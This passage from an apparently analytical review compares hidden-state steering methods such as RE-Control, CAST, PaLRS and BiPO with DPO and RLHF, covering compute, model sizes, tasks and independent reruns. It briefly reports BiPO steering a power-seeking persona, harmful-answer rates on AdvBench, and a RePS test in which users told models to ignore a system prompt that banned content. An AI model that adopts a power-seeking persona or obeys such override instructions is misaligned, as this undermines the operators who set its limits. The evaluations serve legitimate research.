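Pref-CTRL doesn't change the language model's weights, but its value network is large by the standards of this literature. The network has 33.6 million parameters, in two layers that each map 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers and a last layer that reduces them to one. Ashrafi and colleagues trained their DPO baseline with LoRA at rank 8, but they don't state which matrices it covers. If it covers only the query and value matrices, a common default, it adds 4.2 million parameters to Vicuna-7B, an eighth as many as the value network has. Even if it covered every matrix in every layer, it would add only about 20 million.

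The heavier computation comes at generation time. Each gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the value network, or about 67 million multiplications. Ashrafi and colleagues use 100 steps per token, for a total of 6.7 billion, about as many as the 7B model needs to produce a token. Pref-CTRL therefore roughly doubles the computation per token, while DPO adds none once its adapter is merged into the model.

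The paper gives no timings, but Kong and colleagues measured RE-Control, which works in the same way. (The arithmetic in the table is an estimate from the network sizes.)

| Model | Steps per token | Extra arithmetic | Hours without control | Hours with control | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 30 | About 30% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Falcon-7B | 200 | About 100% | 0.67 | 1.93 | 188% |

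Generation time grew more than the amount of computation, probably because the steps must run one after another and each is too small to keep a GPU busy. The timings are somewhat noisy, since a version with a fixed edit ran faster on Falcon than the unmodified model. If time on Vicuna rises in proportion to the number of steps, Pref-CTRL's 100 steps would make generation about 2.4 times slower. The relative slowdown should be smaller on bigger models, because with hidden states of 8,192 numbers the value network would be four times larger, while a 70B model is ten times larger than a 7B one.

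Kong and colleagues describe RE-Control as fast and efficient, and among test-time methods it is. It took 0.85 hours on the same Vicuna task, while controlled decoding, which scores candidate tokens with a reward model or a value network during generation, took 32 to 47 hours. But a developer choosing between RE-Control and DPO would find DPO faster, at 0.60 hours.

Training the value network also takes compute. For each prompt, Pref-CTRL needs an answer from the language model, a score from a 13B reward model, and the hidden states for the preferred and rejected answers. The value network then trains on the saved states for 50 epochs. In the units used for RAHF, the estimated total is nearly 6 per prompt, about the same as one epoch of DPO with LoRA. Pref-CTRL also uses more compute than DPO for each token it generates, so by this estimate it uses more overall.

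RE-Control's saved hidden states also take up storage, as Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) point out in a paper on test-time alignment without training. They note that the method's training data came from 349,000 SHP prompts. Each state takes 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so with answers of up to 128 tokens, the full set could reach about 370 GB.

Kanai and colleagues' own method, AISP, needs no training. It adds random noise to the same last-layer states that RE-Control edits, scores the resulting answers with a reward model, and shifts the noise toward whatever scored well. It reached higher rewards than RE-Control in all 12 of their settings, but in the main experiments it generated 1,024 answers per prompt, in 32 rounds of 32. They timed one round at 7.75 seconds on an A100 GPU with answers of 128 tokens, so a full search takes about four minutes per prompt, and using AISP can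 therefore take far more compute than using a method that needs days of training.

### CAST: the cost of finding 16,384 numbers

CAST's final controllers are tiny and add almost no compute to generation, so most of the compute goes into finding them. For summaries with GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues ranked the attention layers, then scanned the 128 heads in the top eight. The scan switches off one head at a time and scores two summaries for each of 300 posts, which takes about 77,000 forward passes, not counting the layer ranking.

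They then trained 16 single-head controllers, each on the same 8,192 pairs. Together these runs process 131,072 pairs, so the training compute is close to that of one DPO epoch on a dataset 16 times larger, though somewhat lower because the gradients stop at the edited layer. They also trained the every-token and prompt-only versions separately, so comparing the two requires training both.

In the audit that followed, each controller generated summaries of 40 posts at six strengths, and a model judge compared them with human summaries in both orders, for a total of 3,840 summaries and 7,680 verdicts. People checked the results for factual errors, repetition and unfinished text, and kept eight controllers. Another 40 posts were used to set the strength of the combined edit. The count of 16,384 parameters includes none of this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that candidate training and search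 are part of the resources the method requires, and they list the two separately from the final size.

The same list shows that the search was uneven. On summaries, CAST had 16 trained candidates with each model. BiPO had seven with GPT-J and 14 with LION, while LoReFT had one with GPT-J and two with LION. LoReFT scored lower than the SFT model on LION, which may be due more to how few configurations it had than to the method itself.

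On IMDb, the time up to the final test on an H100 GPU was 2,448 seconds for CAST, 2,343 for BiPO and 2,410 for LoReFT. CAST's 256-parameter controller therefore took about 41 minutes on a model with fewer than a billion weights, and was no faster than the other two methods. There is no matching figure for DPO because the DPO models were downloaded, so the experiments can't show that CAST takes less GPU time to train than DPO.

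The data requirement on ConFiQA is small, at 420 questions in total. The 240 training pairs come from a pool of 300 questions that was also used for choosing heads and for validation, and another 120 questions were used to set the strength.

### Where the savings are real

Small edits take little storage and are easy to swap. Suppose a company wants to offer 1,000 versions of a 7B model, each aligned to different preferences. Full copies would take up 14 TB, rank-8 LoRA adapters about 8 GB, and CAST controllers of 16,384 numbers each about 66 MB. Most of the saving comes from replacing full copies with LoRA adapters. Using CAST instead of LoRA matters mainly where memory is very tight or one server must apply many different edits at once.

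Users can switch a hidden-state edit off or adjust its strength without retraining. They can do the same with LoRA adapters that haven't been merged into the weights, because scaling the added matrix has the same effect as changing $a$. CAST's controllers can also be reused on related models. Zhang and colleagues attached controllers trained on an SFT model to its DPO counterpart and reselected only the strength. On summaries with GPT-J under every-token control, the reused controllers had a win rate of 68.6%, against 64.0% for new controllers trained on the DPO model.

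RE-Control saves work when the goal changes. The answers and hidden states it has collected don't depend on the reward model, so a developer with a new reward model can rescore the old answers and retrain only the value network. Retraining takes about half a gigabyte of memory for the network and its optimiser, and doesn't require loading the language model. DPO would need new preference labels and another training run through the whole model.

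PaLRS has the strongest case for efficiency because it involves no training. With Llama 8B on mathematics, La Cava and Tagarelli report that PaLRS took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. SimPO took about 57 times as long as PaLRS. Someone with a hundred good examples and no budget for training would need very little time or compute to try a vector like the one PaLRS uses.

But those 25 seconds produce only one vector, and finding a good one takes a grid search over steering strengths and different samples of 100 pairs. Trying ten samples uses up to 1,000 pairs. The steered model also has to answer a set of test problems at each setting. If that takes one minute per setting, testing about 40 settings takes as long as the time saved over a single DPO run. La Cava and Tagarelli name the grid search as a limitation and call for a more principled way to choose the settings.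 A strength that worked on new models without tuning would preserve most of the hundredfold time saving.

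## Which models and tasks the comparisons used

A developer who wants to replace DPO with a hidden-state method needs the published result to hold for a different model, and probably for a different standard of what makes a good answer. This is the first half of premise P5. The comparisons with RLHF and DPO cover a narrow range of models and standards. The last column gives the cap on answer length in tokens, where known.

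| Method | Rival | Model | Starting checkpoint | Task | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | DPO, and PPO on Llama-2 only | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Llama-2 fine-tuned on HH-RLHF | Chat instructions | – |
| RE-Control | PPO, DPO | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2 fine-tuned on shared chat logs | Chat | 128 |
| Pref-CTRL | DPO | Vicuna-7B, Hermes3-8B | Released chat models | Chat, Reddit questions | – |
| BiPO | DPO | Llama-2-7B-chat | Released chat model, after RLHF | Power-seeking persona | – |
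| PaLRS | DPO, SimPO | Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | After SFT and RLHF | Mathematics, code | – |
| PaLRS | DPO, SimPO | Mistral 7B | After SFT | Mathematics, code | – |
| PaLRS | DPO, SimPO | OLMo 2 7B | After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | – |
| CAST | DPO | GPT-2-large (under 1B) | After SFT | Film reviews | 256 |
| CAST | DPO | GPT-J (6B), LION (8B) | After SFT | Summaries | 100 |
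| CAST | DPO | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B | Released instruction-tuned models | Questions about a passage | 64 |

No model in the table has more than eight billion weights. The ProFS toxicity tests also stayed below that size, using GPT-2 medium and models with six to seven billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-14B, but only to compare ways of choosing attention heads, without a DPO model. Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on Falcon-7B against other test-time methods, but not against PPO or DPO.

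The starting checkpoints affect what a tie means. Four of the five PaLRS models and BiPO's Llama-2-7B-chat had already gone through RLHF or DPO before the experiments began. On those models, the researchers compared adding a vector with running a second round of DPO. If the first round of preference training had already taught the model most of what people prefer, neither addition could improve it much, and the two could tie without either being a good substitute for the first round. Models that have had only SFT give a clearer test, which is one advantage of CAST's experiments on summaries and film reviews.

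The RE-Control and BiPO rows also involve lightly trained DPO models. Kong and colleagues trained DPO with LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-6, a fifth of the rate in the Pref-CTRL paper, whose own DPO baseline was not strong. Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with DPO only in an appendix, on 100 questions about seeking power. They trained DPO for two epochs and the BiPO vector for 20, or about 320 updates against 3,200 if both used all 642 training examples. They measured how far a user could strengthen, weaken or reverse the persona by rescaling the vector or the LoRA adapter, not the quality of the responses. Only BiPO's loss includes the reversal during training, so its wider range is unsurprising.

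### Why size could matter

One reason to expect hidden-state methods to do better on larger models is that these models may represent "an answer people prefer" more cleanly, so that a single direction captures more of it. In a related argument, Zhang and colleagues think post-training often makes a model produce reliably what it could already produce some of the time. They cite a study in which untrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, did better than models trained with reinforcement learning. If this is usually the case, a larger model has more good behaviour to bring out, and a small edit might be enough. But they also cite work reporting that such training does expand reasoning ability, and a small edit seems less likely to supply an ability the model lacks.

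One reason to expect the opposite is that a typical 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as a typical 8B model, but its vector has only twice as many entries. A larger model may also draw finer distinctions. For example, people may want blunt comments on their code and gentle ones after a bereavement, but a fixed vector pushes both answers the same way.

### Experiments at several sizes

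PaLRS is the only method in the table whose developers compared it with DPO at several sizes within one model family. La Cava and Tagarelli report that smaller Llama models gain more, which is true of relative gains, but those look larger when the starting score is low. In percentage points, the gain on GSM8K rose with size, from 7 to 8 to 10, while the gain on HumanEval fell from 10 to 7 to 2. PaLRS's lead over the preference-trained model didn't change steadily with size on either task. With only three sizes, two tasks and a separate search for the best settings each time, I can't see a trend in either direction. The 8B model did tolerate stronger steering than the 1B model, which began to deteriorate at a strength of 0.4 to 0.6.

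Studies of a different task, concept steering, cover a wider range of model sizes. Concept steering means making a model work a given idea into its answers whatever the question. On the *AxBench* (2025) benchmark for this task, steering through hidden states was "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* then introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which builds on BiPO but drops the comparison with a reference model. Its Stanford developers reasoned that staying close to the reference model defeats the purpose of steering, because that model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, in an answer about programming.

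The RePS comparisons used Google's Gemma models. A model judge scored each answer on how well it expressed the target concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and the table gives the combined score out of 2. The steering vector is a single direction, while the LoReFT edit has rank 4 and acts at four layers.

| Model and concept set | Prompting | Vector, SFT loss | Vector, RePS loss | LoReFT, RePS loss |
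|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, first set | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2 2B, second set | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2 9B, first set | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2 9B, second set | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.436 |

The RePS vector's score fell from 108% and 83% of the prompting score on the 2B model to 83% and 58% on the 9B model, but was nearly the same on the 12B and 27B models, at 83% and 82%. The jump in scores between 9B and 12B isn't due to size alone, because the Stanford group also changed the model generation and the set of concepts, raised the answer limit from 128 to 768 tokens, and more than doubled the number of tuning runs. The preference loss beat plain SFT by between 0.04 and 0.10 on the smaller models, but by only 0.01 and 0.04 on the larger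 ones.

LoReFT's rank-4 edit fell to about a third of the vector's score at 27B. If larger models needed changes that one direction can't make, the rank-4 edit should have overtaken the vector as the models grew, so this experiment doesn't support the worry about large models. The low score doesn't prove that one direction is enough, because the developers suspect that a more thorough search for settings would help LoReFT.

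These results include no DPO model. The closest is a small LoRA adapter trained with BiPO's loss, which scored between 0.15 and 0.21 on the 2B and 9B models, far below SFT on the same adapter. These low scores may not carry over to DPO on ordinary preferences, which rarely call for anything as improbable as mentioning a bridge in a programming answer. The loss's tie to the reference model does much less harm when the desired answers are already plausible.

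Prompting also competes with hidden-state methods on ordinary chat. Kong and colleagues found that adding a sentence asking for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" raised Vicuna's win rate from 57.6% to 66.0%, nearly half of RE-Control's gain, with almost no extra computation. Larger models follow instructions better, including an attacker's. When users told the model to ignore a system prompt that banned certain content, the RePS vector, applied in reverse to suppress that content, scored 0.870 on the 12B model and 0.734 on the 27B one, compared with 0.427 and 0.275 for a prompt placed before the user's request. A user's instructions can't remove a vector, and this advantage may matter more as models grow.

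There is very little evidence on models above 27B. The 70B experiments in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* show that BiPO can run at that size, but not how it would compare with DPO. When CAST was tested on film reviews with Qwen2.5-14B, the attention heads selected by its own scan changed sentiment less than the heads from two other selection methods, and less than one of the three random sets. By contrast, the heads selected by the scan on GPT-2-large gave CAST its best result against DPO. The two models differ in maker and training as well as size, so the cause of the different results is unclear, but a developer would have to check the choice of heads again for each model.

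### Which preferences the tests covered

The preferences in the table are for positive film reviews, good summaries of Reddit posts, answers that follow a supplied passage, good single-turn chat replies, a power-seeking persona, and correct mathematics and code. Only the summaries and the chat replies resemble the broad judgements usually used in RLHF.

The answers were also capped at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. In one example from Kong and colleagues, the unmodified model's numbered list breaks off just after the "3". They instruct the judge not to penalise answers that the cap cuts short. This is fair to both methods, but the comparison doesn't show whether an edit that acts on every token still works well a thousand tokens later. Kong and colleagues did test RE-Control on unfamiliar input, using harmful questions from the HarmfulQA dataset, and it had the highest win rate when combined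 with prompting. They compared it only with other test-time methods in that test, so the results don't show whether DPO would have handled the change in input better or worse.

GSM8K is weak evidence about human preference because it scores only the final number. If two answers both reach 42, one through clear steps and the other through muddled ones, nearly everyone would prefer the first, but GSM8K scores them the same. La Cava and Tagarelli chose mathematics and code because correctness is objective, which makes the scores easier to trust but less informative about preference. Correctness and preference scores can differ widely, as with RAHF's PPO baseline, which came first on GSM8K and last on AlpacaEval.

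It is also uncertain whether the PaLRS vectors carry a preference for correct mathematics in particular. On OLMo, the vector computed from code pairs raised the GSM8K score by 4.9%, slightly more than the vector computed from mathematics pairs (3.7%). On Llama 8B, the code vector also helped with mathematics, though less than the mathematics vector did. La Cava and Tagarelli take this as a sign that steering on one task can benefit the other. But both vectors may instead promote something more general, such as careful working or an answer format that the scoring program can read. Any such shared effect doesn't help every model, since the code vector lowered the GSM8K score on Llama 1B by 9.9%.

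### Personal preferences and the PRISM study

All of these tests assume one shared preference, but people often disagree about what makes a good answer. The PRISM dataset records such disagreements in ratings from people with varied backgrounds and values. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses PRISM to steer Llama-3.1-8B. The thesis compares steered models with the unsteered one and has no RLHF or DPO baseline, but it measures the trade-off between steering strength and text quality in unusual detail.

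Diaconescu first computed one vector for everybody, from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and added it at layers 16 to 22. The target was an answer about as toxic as the one the user had preferred, according to Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. With $S$ for the scores on toxicity, profanity and identity attacks, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^\star$ for the preferred one, the error is

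$$\mathrm{MAE} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big\|S(y) - S(y^\star)\big\|_1$$

which is the average gap across the three scores. Each strength in the table was tried on the same 100 prompts, and the p-values come from a test against the unsteered model.

| Steering strength | Average error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0215 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 | 0.094 |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 | 0.007 |
| 1.0 | 0.0183 | 0.113 |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 | 0.686 |
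| 2.0 | 0.0199 | 0.530 |

The error was smallest at 0.3, but only the result at 0.6 was significant, perhaps because a few prompts accounted for much of the average improvement at 0.3. At 0.6, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 67.4%, compared with 66.8% without steering. Nearly all the improvement came from sensitive or borderline prompts, and results on harmless factual questions hardly changed.

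Text quality then collapses. Perplexity rises from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a steering strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the model gets stuck repeating itself. According to Diaconescu, the disturbance accumulates over the answer because each new token builds on stored states that the vector has already shifted. If that is right, testing on short answers understates the risk of steering.

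The error at 2.0 is still lower than with no steering, so someone checking only toxicity scores would have accepted this useless text, along with the gibberish in the ProFS experiment. Any comparison of a steered model with DPO therefore needs to measure text quality separately, at the steering strength it reports.

A single vector can also move an answer away from what a particular user wanted. One user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred an answer that engaged with the claim. The steered model gave a hedged answer instead, and the error more than doubled.

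Diaconescu personalised the steering by building four vectors for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, then mixing them with weights inferred from each user's ratings or choices. The better version shifted the model's probabilities towards the user's preferred answer on 59.9% of 197 records, and the other version did so on 55.3%, where chance is 50%. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, only the first result is clearly better than chance, and Diaconescu reports that the advantage over the shared vector is within sampling error. Steering may be a practical way to personalise a model, since DPO would need an adapter for each user, but the evidence is still limited.

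### What developers do after pretraining

Offline DPO is often one of several stages in the recipes that developers publish. La Cava and Tagarelli list how the makers of their five models trained them. Meta used SFT and RLHF for the Llama models, Mistral used SFT alone, and OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The 2026 work on Apertus 1.5 tested combinations of offline and online training. All of these methods train the weights, and none of the recipes replaces preference or reinforcement training with a hidden-state method. These are only a handful of open models, so they can't show what the developers of the largest closed models do.

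A hidden-state method that matches offline DPO at 7B has matched only one stage of such a recipe, on a small model. PaLRS, BiPO and CAST learn from fixed pairs, as offline DPO does, so a tie suggests they learn about as much from those pairs as DPO does. Online training can bring further gains, as iterative DPO did in the controlled test described earlier. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds information too, because it can reward correct solutions that aren't in any dataset.

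None of the comparisons in the table tests a hidden-state method against the whole recipe. That would require starting with two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, giving one the full sequence of training and applying the hidden-state method to the other. PaLRS on OLMo 2 is the closest to current practice, because that model had been through all three stages. The vector raised both scores, which is some evidence that steering can improve a fully trained model, but the gain depended on the training that steering would have to replace.

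## Repeat runs and independent comparisons

A developer also needs to know whether anyone outside the original group can obtain the published result, which is the second half of premise P5. Checks of this kind come in roughly three grades:

- a code rerun, in which someone runs the developers' own code again
- a rebuild, in which another group writes its own version from the published description
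- a neutral comparison, in which a group with no method to promote trains and tunes all the rivals itself

Rerunning a paper's code can reveal a lucky random seed or a number copied wrongly into a table, but it repeats any bug in the code. Reimplementing the method from scratch may reveal the bug too. Neither does much to correct for a weak baseline. Anyone who reran RAHF's experiments exactly as published would get the same poor PPO model and the same 43-point lead over it. To test whether a hidden-state method matches RLHF or DPO, an independent group also has to retrain the baseline, and preferably tune it.

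Most later runs of these methods don't fit any grade neatly, because they come from groups running an older method as a baseline for their own new one.

### RAHF

Liu et al. state that a colleague reproduced RAHF's results. This makes a fluke less likely, but it isn't an independent check, because a colleague can ask the developers which settings work, may well use their code and data, and has some interest in the outcome. Repeating the RAHF runs also can't resolve the main doubt about RAHF, which is how well PPO and DPO could have done.

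The evidence that RAHF outperforms DPO still comes from one group, and no outside rerun of RAHF against PPO or DPO is known. Several later papers, including those by Ashrafi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, discuss RAHF but test other methods. Kong and colleagues also left it out of their baselines, and they call it "notably more complex" than RE-Control. The need to fine-tune whole helper models may be the reason other groups haven't tested it.

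### RE-Control's original results

Other groups have rerun RE-Control more often than any other method discussed here. In the original experiments, Kong and colleagues took 300 HH-RLHF prompts and had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the answers people had preferred.

| Method | Vicuna-7B: win rate (%) | Falcon-7B: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.6 | 42.3 |
| Fixed edit to the hidden state | 64.3 | 52.6 |
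| Prompting | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Controlled decoding with a reward model | 72.3 | – |
| Controlled decoding with a value network | 74.6 | 49.6 |
| The same, with prompting | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 |
| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3 | 62.6 |

The gain over the unmodified model is large, at 18 points on Vicuna and nearly 16 on Falcon, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either. The lead over the best rival is much less secure. On Vicuna it is one point, or three prompts out of 300, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. On Falcon it is 5.4 points over the fixed edit, with a standard error of about 4. (The text of the paper gives that last lead as 9.7%, which the table doesn't support.)

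The near-tie on Vicuna isn't surprising, because both methods used the same value network. What separates them there is speed, with RE-Control far ahead.

Kong and colleagues also report that RE-Control beat PPO and DPO on Vicuna in win rate, average reward, text diversity and coherence, but they show the values only in a chart. PPO and DPO each had one configuration. PPO trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for up to 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 1.4e-5. The published list of settings doesn't include a KL coefficient, which Ivison and colleagues found to matter in their own PPO runs. For RE-Control, Kong and colleagues chose the step size and the number of steps using 1,000 validation prompts.

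### RE-Control against DPO, run again

Ashrafi and colleagues reran RE-Control from its official code as the baseline for Pref-CTRL and trained a DPO model for the same tests. Earlier sections compared that DPO model with Pref-CTRL. The table shows the DPO model's win-rate lead over RE-Control, in percentage points.

| Data and model | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
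|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| SHP, Hermes3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 3.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3 | 1.3 | −5.3 | 2.7 |

DPO leads in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 is 3.2 points. Kong and colleagues reported that RE-Control beat DPO on Vicuna with HH-RLHF, but here DPO wins on that combination under every judge, by an average of 4.9 points. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the gap is 7.9 points, which is more than four standard errors.

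Differences in DPO training may partly explain the conflicting results. The two groups used almost the same training setup, but Ashrafi and colleagues set the learning rate five times higher. If that change alone lifted DPO above RE-Control, the original comparison used an undertrained DPO model.

Ashrafi and colleagues also changed RE-Control, taking 100 steps per token instead of the original 30 and training the value network on scores from a different reward model. The two papers used different judges as well. Any of these differences could have lowered RE-Control's win rate. Nobody has published a comparison of RE-Control at 30 and 100 steps against DPO at both learning rates. It would show which of those two changes mattered and would need only one additional DPO run.

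The other two advantages that Kong and colleagues claimed over DPO, in diversity and coherence, mostly disappeared. RE-Control's text was slightly more varied than DPO's in three of the four settings, with a clear gap only on SHP with Vicuna, and coherence differed by no more than 0.01 in any setting.

### RE-Control against other test-time methods

Later runs support parts of the original paper's main claim, that RE-Control outperforms other test-time methods.

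In Ashrafi and colleagues' tests with Hermes3 on HH-RLHF, RE-Control beat best-of-N sampling under all three judges, by 0.2, 5.1 and 1.0 points, but lost to conditional activation steering under two of them. With 1,000 prompts, these gaps are too small to be good evidence of a real difference, except under the DeepSeek judge.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced SEA in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. SEA drafts an answer, then repeatedly adjusts the token scores of the whole answer to raise the reward. They ran RE-Control as an additional baseline on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through SFT only. The tests included AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA.

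| Method | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (%) | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 14.42 | 62 | 66.67 |
| Best of 64 | 8.85 | 72 | – |
| Controlled decoding with a reward model (ARGS) | 8.27 | 73 | – |
| Rejection sampling | 6.00 | 67 | – |
| Chunk-level beam search | 6.35 | 64 | 75.00 |
| RE-Control | 7.70 | 74 | 80.00 |
| SEA | 3.85 | 76 | 83.33 |

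On a model that Kong and colleagues never tried, RE-Control nearly halved the rate of harmful answers and raised the HH-RLHF win rate by 13 points, slightly less than the gains of 16 and 18 points in the original paper. These results are the best independent evidence for RE-Control's basic effect.

RE-Control's rank among the competing methods is less clear. On 520 harmful requests, it gave seven more harmful answers than beam search. On truthfulness, it did better than every method except SEA. All four HH-RLHF percentages fit a sample of 60 prompts, or any multiple of 60. If the sample was 60, RE-Control beat beam search on HH-RLHF by three prompts.

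Yuan and colleagues include no model that they trained with PPO or DPO, but they do test Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, which went through SFT, RLHF and dedicated safety training. It gave harmful answers to 0.77% of the AdvBench requests. An SFT-only version of the same base model answered 65.96% harmfully, and SEA lowered that figure to 5.58%. Meta had far more data than the developers of the SFT-only model, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of RLHF with test-time methods. It does suggest how much such a method must improve before it can replace a company's full safety training.

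### Twelve settings in which RE-Control lost to best-of-N

The least favourable results come from Kanai and colleagues. Their method, AISP, and best-of-N sampling with 1,024 answers per prompt both reached higher rewards than RE-Control in all 12 settings they tested. The researchers used three base models and trained RE-Control's value network on scores from two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus. The rewards in the table are UltraRM scores. Diversity measures how little an answer repeats itself, and a score of 1 means that it repeats no phrases of two to four words.

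| Base model and reward model | SHP: best of 1,024 | SHP: RE-Control | SHP: RE-Control's diversity | HH-RLHF: best of 1,024 | HH-RLHF: RE-Control | HH-RLHF: RE-Control's diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | −1.78 | −5.67 | 0.84 | −3.08 | −4.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | −2.38 | −9.28 | 0.84 | −2.62 | −7.54 | 0.78 |
| Gemma3-4B, UltraRM | −3.43 | −9.97 | 0.86 | −2.60 | −9.00 | 0.35 |
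| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | −3.83 | −5.24 | 0.86 | −3.71 | −10.24 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | −6.42 | −9.62 | 0.79 | −5.02 | −11.28 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B, Eurus | −6.45 | −10.1 | 0.85 | −4.82 | −10.81 | 0.00003 |

The two methods had very different budgets, since RE-Control writes one answer and best-of-N writes 1,024. Kanai and colleagues also measured how far RE-Control moved Llama-3-8B on SHP prompts when it used UltraRM, and found a KL divergence of only 0.172. The usual formula for best-of-N sampling gives

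$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 0.19 for two answers and 5.9 for 1,024. By this measure, RE-Control changed the model about as much as picking the better of two answers would. Its reward of about −9.3 therefore says little about what RE-Control can do when someone turns it up.

The opposite problem appears in four of the six HH-RLHF settings, where diversity is 0.35 or less, meaning the text is highly repetitive. With Gemma and Eurus, diversity is practically zero. Kong and colleagues saw the same collapse when they changed the hidden states too much, which is probably what happened in these runs.

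The likely cause is that Kanai and colleagues tuned only the value network's learning rate, over seven values, and took the other settings from RE-Control's code. Kong and colleagues themselves used different settings for Vicuna and Falcon, so those settings don't transfer between models. They don't transfer between reward models either, because the size of each edit depends on the slope of the value network, and Kanai and colleagues note that the two reward models score on different scales. The difference in scale can't fully explain the collapse, since Eurus caused none on SHP.

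In three of the four combinations of dataset and reward model, RE-Control came closest to best-of-N on Vicuna, the model its developers had tuned it for. The exception was HH-RLHF with Eurus, where its text broke down on all three models.

One part of the original ranking held up, as RE-Control earned a higher reward than ARGS in 9 of the 12 settings. ARGS, which controls decoding with a reward model, was among the strongest rivals in the original paper. But here it also performed poorly, which Kanai and colleagues attribute to a reward model that can't judge unfinished answers, so beating it shows little.

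In this rerun, Kanai and colleagues also found and corrected a fault that simply repeating the code would not have revealed. The public version of RE-Control didn't apply the HH-RLHF preprocessing, which removes the dataset's own answer from the prompt and adds speaker labels. It is unclear how much this affected the results of anyone who ran the uncorrected code.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, also tried RE-Control. They write that it gave inferior results, consistent with those of Kanai and colleagues, and that they left it out of their comparison because they had limited computing power. They give no numbers or settings for these runs, so the remark adds almost nothing to the evidence.

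Together, the reruns support the claim that RE-Control improves on an unmodified model, but not that it generally outperforms other test-time methods. It does about as well as several of them when run near its original settings, and it can fail badly on a new model or with a new reward model.

### BiPO and LoReFT against DPO

Neither BiPO nor LoReFT began as a substitute for DPO, so the most informative comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested both against CAST. They used the released code and each method's own training loss, and compared the results with the same downloaded DPO models.

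| Task and model | BiPO (%) | LoReFT (%) | BiPO minus DPO | LoReFT minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, answer occurrence, Llama-3-8B | 81.98 | 82.96 | −6.94 | −5.96 |
| ConFiQA, answer occurrence, Qwen2-7B | 84.91 | 89.94 | +5.61 | +10.64 |
| ConFiQA, exact match, Llama-3-8B | 70.80 | 52.05 | +26.81 | +8.06 |
| ConFiQA, exact match, Qwen2-7B | 75.15 | 77.25 | +71.29 | +73.39 |
| TL;DR win rate, GPT-J | 51.86 | 47.07 | −10.25 | −15.04 |
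| TL;DR win rate, LION | 78.03 | 67.48 | −6.64 | −17.19 |

Whether the two methods match DPO depends on the task. Both often beat it on ConFiQA but lose to it on summaries, by 7 to 17 points. On the film-review task, neither reached DPO's reward at any strength that Zhang and colleagues tried.

Even within ConFiQA, whether a steering vector beats DPO depends on the model. On answer occurrence, DPO beats both methods with Llama-3-8B and loses to both with Qwen2-7B. With 2,048 test questions per model, each gap is well outside sampling error. DPO scored almost 10 points lower with Qwen2-7B than with Llama-3-8B, so the Qwen2-7B DPO model may simply be weaker.

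The exact-match leads look spectacular but mean less, because that score is largely a test of format.

LoReFT's win on Qwen2-7B may not depend on hidden states. LoReFT learns only from good answers and still reached 89.94% on answer occurrence, so the task may not require comparing good answers with bad ones. SFT on the same short answers with an ordinary LoRA adapter might do just as well, but Zhang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include that run.

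LoReFT's losses on summaries are uncertain too, because it had far fewer candidate configurations there than CAST.

### Why older methods lose in newer papers

A group that introduces a method has a strong incentive to tune it well and usually knows how, but it has less reason to spend weeks tuning a competing method. This is why RAHF beat a PPO model that had scored below SFT. Hidden-state methods are neglected in the same way when they become baselines for newer methods.

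The number of settings tried gives a rough idea of the advantage from tuning. Kanai and colleagues searched 64 combinations of three settings for AISP and seven learning rates for RE-Control. Suppose the two methods are equally good and their scores across settings follow the same normal distribution. On average, the best of 64 scores would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of seven about 1.4, so the larger search alone would give a lead of nearly one standard deviation. Real settings overlap, and a few usually matter much more than the rest, so this calculation shows only the direction of the bias.

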